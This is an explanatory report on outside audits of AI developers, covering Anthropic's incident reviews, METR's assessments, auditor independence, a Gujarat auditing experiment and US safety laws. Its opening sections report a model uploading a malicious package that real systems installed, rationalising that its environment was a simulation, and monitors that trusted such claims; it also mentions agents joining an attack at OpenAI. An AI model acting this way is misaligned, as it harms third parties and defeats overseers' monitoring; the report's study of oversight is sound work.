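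Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures. A misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet, and the models regularly wrote in their reasoning that the real systems were part of a simulation, which they seemed to believe. After a longer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

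The case of Claude Mythos 5 shows how Anthropic reached this view. The model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers later re-ran the model from chosen points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour did not change meaningfully. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

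The July explanation was also more comfortable for the company, since a wrong network setting is much easier to fix than a model's tendency to rationalise. But Anthropic corrected it voluntarily and published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis. It also disclosed that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe, and that one set of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's written claim that nothing around it was real.

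Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The terms are broader than OpenAI's were. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it considers necessary. METR's list of publications up to November 5 includes no report from this investigation.

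The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, had meanwhile found similar behaviour in far fewer runs. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (Wilson interval 11% to 35%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, which it no longer does by default, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. The rate therefore can't be applied to ordinary use or compared with three incidents in 141,000 transcripts. The result does show that a small outside test can expose a serious problem if the setup gives the model a chance to misbehave.

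### Reading a risk report and reading the data behind it

METR has also assessed Anthropic's risk reports, with very different amounts of access. Its review of the February report found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The review had some effect on the report. METR (2026) published the original review with an updated one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another update if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

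The October 20 review covered misalignment in the August edition. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but changed none of their conclusions while it was checking the text.

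Because the company didn't use its veto, a reader can be fairly confident that this review says what the reviewers meant. But if a company can veto every review, the published ones are only those it allowed, and readers can't tell how many harsher ones it stopped. For the same reason, a shop should ask the refund agent's maker how many assessments it commissioned, as well as what the published one found.

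METR had much deeper access for its November 5 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It kept the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

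The question mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold's two conditions. Progress in capabilities must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and this must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to rud.is, the company was less confident in that rating than before because models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests.

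*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report, which left readers with different impressions. Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

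The public statement was true on these figures, and an outsider who checked only whether it was true would have passed it. METR had also read the private version, so it could see that the public statement left out the most important part, the closeness to the threshold.

METR's own estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. On Anthropic's version of a broad index of benchmark scores, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks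 than its competitors' models.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is exactly twice as fast, that share means AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. Whether this meets Anthropic's second condition depends on whether AI has to explain the whole doubling or only most of it, so assessors who agree on every number could still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

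On the same day, METR published its assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said more cautiously in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. This is her personal opinion; she works at METR but did not take part in this assessment or see the unredacted version.

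In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is believable, since details of training and computing power are valuable to competitors. But because of the redactions, readers can't easily settle the central question themselves and have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

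METR's agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which parts of the argument lack public support and later assessors have a list of what to request. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and nobody can test this from the published text.

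### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the material would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions. It says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, have expertise in testing advanced models, and hold no equity in the company they assess.

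Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

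Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. This is a clear improvement on the terms of the October 20 review. But EconoTimes notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, and the November 5 assessment shows that redactions can leave a report with a conclusion but little public evidence.

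An evaluator who uses a company's tools every day may find an undocumented, unmonitored way to run agents. But working closely with staff for months can also make an evaluator more sympathetic to them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics already question some evaluators' independence on other grounds.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had published its own approach to risk assessment, including what readers should learn when a company removes something. METR applied this in both November 5 documents, disclosing at the top that Anthropic had redaction rights and whether important evidence is missing. Any buyer can adopt this modest requirement. For example, a shop could reject an assessment of the refund agent unless the assessor is free to say that the maker removed material and whether the conclusion depends on it.

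On July 28, METR had also proposed how independent researchers could investigate an AI system's tendencies after a misalignment incident. According to its summary, the proposal covers the questions an investigation should answer, the access it might need and how to share the findings. The investigators arrived at OpenAI on the evening of July 29 for a visit that was supposed to last two days.

### Which of these were audits

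METR's November review of the section on automated research meets the definition of an audit on one question, whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold in the company's policy. Anthropic had made a claim about how much AI was speeding up its research, and METR examined internal evidence and published a conclusion.

The audit was still unusual because Anthropic wrote the criterion itself, and its August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous edition. METR also said only that a crossing was "plausible", which is less definite than a pass or a fail. Auditors of company accounts keep most of their working papers private too, so the redactions don't disqualify the review. But those auditors follow published standards on how much evidence is enough, and no comparable standards exist for judging whether AI has doubled the pace of a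 company's research.

The other engagements were external assessments. METR set no pass mark when it examined the four companies for the Frontier Risk Report, and no company had claimed that its agents could not start a rogue deployment. The investigators at OpenAI set out to reconstruct events. The October 20 review tested Anthropic's argument and published a conclusion, but the reviewers' only evidence was Anthropic's document, and they needed the company's permission to publish. Anthropic's transcript scans were first-party checks, however large they became.

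METR wrote in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make structured claims about loss of control that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control.

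Her objection is convincing for broad claims such as "the risk of losing control is low", but weaker for narrow claims about what a company does. An outsider could confirm today whether a company's monitoring covers every way its staff run agents, or whether a search for incidents covered every transcript in which an agent had internet access. Anthropic's own checks failed on both points.

| Engagement | Access and time | Company's power over the text | Main result | Audit? |
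|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Most capable internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | Redaction and silent exit; no approval of the public report | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones | No |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts; more than 70,000 messages and files | Redaction; OpenAI set the scope | About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack | No |
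| Anthropic's own scans, July 2026 onwards | 141,000 transcripts, then 481 million | Complete control | Three incidents, then a fourth | No, a first-party check |
| METR's review of October 20, 2026 | Internal version of the risk report only | Veto and redaction; Anthropic used neither | An opinion on the written argument about misalignment | No |
| METR's assessment and review of November 5, 2026 | About eleven weeks, 15 interviews, private risk report, internal data | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Low catastrophic risk; threshold plausibly crossed | Yes, on the threshold |
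| METR's employee-like access, announced October 15, 2026 | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Some redaction; no veto | METR will publish its risk assessments | Depends on the criteria for each assessment |

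## Who the auditors are, who pays them and who checks them

A shop that reads "independently audited" on the refund agent's website doesn't know what kind of auditor did the work. An accountant, a nonprofit research group and a government laboratory would examine different things, even if all were honest. The shop also needs to know who paid the auditor and who would notice if the work was poor.

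### The kinds of auditor now at work

| Kind | Examples | Best placed to examine | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification bodies | BSI, Schellman | Policies, responsibilities and records | The audited company | Accreditation bodies |
| Accounting firms | Firms that issue SOC 2 reports | Whether controls worked over a period | The audited company | The accounting profession |
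| Nonprofit evaluators | METR, Transluce | What models can do, how they behave, how well a company monitors them | Mainly donors, though companies may give free use of their models | Nobody outside; some follow voluntary rules |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities, such as hacking | Taxpayers | The government |
| Consultancies | Accenture | Procedures in large organisations | The audited company | Nobody, for this kind of work |

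No single type of auditor covers everything a buyer might want to know. An accountant can match the refund agent's payments to their approvals but may not know how to poison its memory. A researcher who studies deceptive models may never have tested a payment control. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team should have a counterpart for each role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Few organisations could assemble such a team alone, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia.

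The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists three other arrangements that policymakers are considering: private "independent verification organisations" that would certify models against specific claims, a single testing body for the whole industry, and a government body that would approve AI systems before release.

### How an auditor loses independence

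The company that wants a good report usually chooses and pays the auditor. A strict auditor may lose the next contract, and a company that expects a bad result can look for a more lenient one. Anthropic, which is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, has acknowledged this problem. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better.

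An auditor who takes no fee can still depend on the company for access. Evaluators can't do the next assessment if they lose access, so they have a reason to avoid quarrels over small points. METR admitted that it had this incentive in its dealings over redactions.

Friendship can have a similar effect. Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

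Auditors may also hope to work for the company, or may have just left it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published independence rules called AEF-1. Evaluators who follow them state whether any of their staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this disclosure leaves out job offers, recent employment and past consulting. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

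Bak-Coleman gives examples from published work. One member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Another METR employee had left OpenAI before contributing to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the employee's earlier job there.

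An auditor's ties to a competitor of the company it audits also matter. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow it to do the work. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines follow a stricter rule. A panel member with a tie to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

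AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, so an honest evaluator would have to report most of these ties anyway. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks was METR's own disclosures. But a general duty lets evaluators decide which of their ties are worth mentioning, and specific questions would make it harder to leave one out.

### What happened when auditors in Gujarat stopped depending on their clients

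Some of the best evidence on how auditors are paid and chosen comes from factories. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

From 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor, who measured their air and water pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, well below the cost of taking and analysing all the samples, and many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and writing down convenient numbers.

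The researchers took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
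- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut this rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the change in incentives rather than from a better set of auditors.

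The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants, and it could order a plant's electricity cut off.

### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if there were no repeat measurements, and could still win work by being known for leniency if assignment weren't random. They caution that the findings may not hold in other industries.

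The design would probably transfer best to ordinary business agents, because they have many makers, a growing number of auditors, and plenty of results that a second person can check. Makers of customer-service agents could pay into a common fund, whose managers would pick an auditor at random and have another firm repeat one audit in five. An auditor who invented the results of five audits would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them repeated. The fund would need to keep a frozen copy of each agent and its memory, because otherwise the second firm might test a different system.

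Someone would also have to act on the audit results. A regulator could penalize the plants in Gujarat, while the refund agent's maker may face only dissatisfied customers.

The design is much harder to copy for the leading AI developers. Only a few teams can assess them, so a lottery would often pick the evaluator the company would have chosen anyway. A repeat audit could also differ from the first without anyone having been dishonest, because there is no agreed way to measure how much AI speeds up a company's research, whereas pollution has agreed units and instruments.

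METR takes no fee from the companies, so it mostly doesn't have the problem that a central fund would solve. Even with such a fund, METR would still need the company's invitation.

There is no evidence that AI auditors invent results as the auditors in Gujarat did. The experiment is most useful as a warning that formal safeguards can fail. Gujarat required certification and rotation and threatened auditors with a ban, but these measures did little while the client still picked the auditor and nobody repeated the measurements.

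### The dispute over METR

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give embedded evaluators "such as METR" lasting access, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority over the company.

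METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who normally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

METR accepts free use of models from AI companies, a benefit Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges traces METR's origins to an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors invest in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to Gyges, METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving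 had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start but concedes that this can't be proved.

Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), extended the complaint to the whole field. Wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board, advised Transluce at its start, and co-founded AIUC. Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to imagine the same network around oil companies. He is criticizing the structure and how it looks to the public, and does not claim that any particular evaluator acted dishonestly.

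METR's published work is evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. METR publicly faulted the February risk report. In November, after Gyges wrote, it announced that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's warning threshold. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so an evaluator that wanted to please it would have had good reason to keep quiet. Readers still can't rule out subtler effects, such as gentler wording or a question that nobody pursued.

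Some of METR's engagements are also much weaker than others. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) reports that it worked unpaid and wrote the first draft, but that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, but its main evidence was information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview.

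The complaints about size and authority are harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic. The small team that studied the speed of Anthropic's research could not also have checked every safeguard in the company. METR also can't compel anyone to hand over a document or delay a release. Bank supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Amodei's comparison therefore fits the on-site work and the access but not the powers, which only a government could grant.

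Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise, no equity holdings, and no financial or operational dependence on the company they assess. METR's refusal of fees is consistent with the requirement for independence, although its embedded team relies on Anthropic's equipment and permission. Accenture's fee is harder to reconcile with that requirement, unless it is too small to matter to a consultancy of that size. A reader would also need to know what other business Accenture and Anthropic do together.

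### Whether employees can talk to an outsider

Auditors learn much of what they know from employees, so what happens to employees who talk matters. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information".

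The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no specifics.

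Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. An employee dismissed for breaking a reasonable confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator would look much the same in public as one punished for candour under such a rule. The three researchers fear that the way the company communicated about their dismissals has already discouraged open disagreement over safety. If so, the next assessor to interview OpenAI's staff may get more cautious answers, and will have trouble distinguishing an employee who knows of no problem from one who is afraid to mention it.

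Written permission for staff to share information, agreed before the work starts, would help more than a general promise of openness. Anthropic's agreement for METR's study of its four incidents lets employees share confidential information with METR. The auditor of the refund agent could ask for a similar clause that names the kinds of information staff may share, bars the maker from punishing anyone who stays within it, and allows interviews without a manager in the room. The auditor should also report any interview the maker refused.

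### Who checks the auditors

The auditors who certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001 have someone above them. The refund agent's maker hires a certification body, and an accreditation body, usually a national one, can assess whether that certification body is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006 provides criteria for this. It adds rules for AI to an older standard for bodies that certify management systems of all kinds. The final draft from ISO (2025) contains these requirements:

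- A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It can point out where a client could improve but not recommend a specific solution.
- It may not perform a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection".
- Its audit teams must understand AI, the relevant law and the client's business. One person doesn't need all of this knowledge, as long as the team has it.
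- It must carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

The published edition also includes binding rules on how long an audit should take, according to the table of contents reproduced by iTeh Standards. Such rules make it harder for certification bodies to win clients by skimping on the work, as auditors did in Gujarat. But the maker still chooses and pays the certification body.

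No organization yet accredits auditors to check whether an AI developer followed its safety framework or whether its models could evade monitoring. AIUC accredits auditors, but only for its own standard. An accreditor for these checks would need agreed audit methods to test applicants on, and Cotra argues that none exist for loss of control.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. They also want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on PCAOB, the nonprofit set up under a 2002 law to oversee the auditors of US public companies. PCAOB decides who may audit these companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. The AI version would write its own standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

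This would provide something like Gujarat's repeat checks, but not its random assignment of auditors or central payment. US companies still choose and pay their auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the US securities regulator argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law did not require this. Brundage and colleagues therefore add safeguards such as compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

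Several of the proposal's many co-authors work for METR, Transluce, Apollo Research or AIUC, which such an overseer might one day supervise. They know the work well but have an interest in rules their employers could meet. According to the proposal, co-authorship does not imply endorsement by anyone's employer.

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised in a White House accord to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She recommends minimum qualifications, public methods, disclosure of conflicts before work begins and independent review of the assessors' work.

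The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Stricter qualifications would favour established firms like hers over small research groups. Even so, anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord.

Desai also warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it assesses, yet she calls the joint offering from AICPA and AIUC a promising step. AIUC helps its clients close gaps before it tests them. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited. By Desai's standard, a shop buying the refund agent should ask who designed the $500 limit and whether the same people later tried to get past it.

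## What laws and government agreements require of companies and auditors

No US or EU law requires the maker of the refund agent to hire an auditor. Most of the rules made since 2024 apply to developers of the most powerful models, and they still rely heavily on what those developers report about themselves. The rules differ in what a company must publish, what an outsider must check, who sees the result and the consequences of a false statement. Few mention agents, and none mentions persistent memory.

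### The White House accord of September 29, 2026

President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page voluntary agreement at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These are the same document, since the date, the signatures and the four commitments match.

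The list of signatories also varies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia appear in every version. Elon Musk signed for xAI, but the White House named SpaceX in December. SpaceX had announced in February that it was acquiring xAI (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*), so the number of companies is still six.

Each company committed to four "layers of controls and audits":

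1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
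4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The third commitment calls for a test of operating effectiveness, which neither California nor New York requires. But the test only checks whether a safeguard works as the company intended. A monitor designed to read one session in 500 would pass if it did so, even though it would miss almost every bad session. To judge whether the safeguard is adequate, an auditor would need a criterion from outside the company, and the accord doesn't provide one.

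The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, and *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
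| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors must be in place a month before the standards they would audit against are due. This could be useful if they point out vague standards while the companies are still drafting them, but an auditor who helps write the standards would later be judging their own advice. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet all of its deadlines without a completed audit.

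The auditors' job isn't entirely clear. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are to "monitor model safety", while under the accord they assess whether the company's controls work. Monthly model tests could be enough for the first task, but the second requires checking logs and settings and interviewing staff.

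The accord is supposed to give customers and the public confidence, but none of its four commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, or even the auditor's name. The reports go to the board committee.

The accord also sets no penalty for falsely claiming compliance. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. A company that lied might still break laws against deceiving customers or investors, but those laws already applied before the accord. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start", and the signatories accepted that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

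The four commitments don't mention agents, memory or human approval of an agent's actions, but the wording about hacking is clearly meant to cover agents. Mascellino connects it to the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed, in which models got out of their test environments.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The company that makes the refund agent is neither, because it uses someone else's model.

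California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Companies used to follow such frameworks by choice, but a developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. A developer can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties" to assess risks and safeguards. These are duties to disclose, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that.

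An earlier draft of the bill would have required independent audits every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The final version does not require developers to undergo an audit.

SB 53's rules on false statements are its most important provisions for self-declared conformance. Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make one about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

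The exception applies only if the statement was both sincere and reasonable. Suppose a developer sincerely but wrongly states that its biological-weapons filters cover all its traffic, and nobody has checked. A court would decide whether the statement was reasonable, and the developer would have a better case if an outsider had recently checked the coverage. So the law gives companies some reason to commission audits, even though it doesn't require them.

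The financial deterrent is fairly weak. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty, but legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, and a public finding that a company lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine.

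The public doesn't see everything that a company reports under the law. Large developers assess the risks of using their own models internally and send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. From 2027 the office will publish annual reports on these incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form (DLA Piper, 2025), so a buyer won't be able to look up a particular company's record there.

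A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules are stricter than the terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report, from which some supporting details were removed without a note. But they apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, which normally don't include an outside assessor's report.

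SB 53 forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR could not clearly rely on this part of the law. Written permission to speak to the auditor is therefore still worth having. Legislators also removed contractors from these protections, although contractors may be the first to notice that a filter is missing from the tools they use.

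SB 53 addresses oversight, though it doesn't use the word "agent" or mention persistent memory. Its catastrophic risks include a model carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be theft or assault if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight", and a model evading the control of its developer or user. The harm must come from a single incident and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The refund agent would have to pay about 1.6 million wrongful refunds of $640 each in one incident to reach that amount.

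### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be closer to California's law. The legislature did so in early 2026, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York will require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report with each new frontier model, much as California does. Its ban on false statements is also modelled on California's SB 53. The main differences are in supervision. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and creates an office to supervise them inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

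This bill, too, originally required a yearly outside audit but lost that requirement before it passed. In both states, a developer must tell the truth about whether it follows its framework, but no outsider has to check. The New York office could still be important, because a supervisor with its own staff is more likely to ask for the evidence behind a statement than an attorney general who hears about it after something has gone wrong.

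### Proposals for compulsory assessment in the United States

Several 2026 proposals would go further. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups them into state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans.

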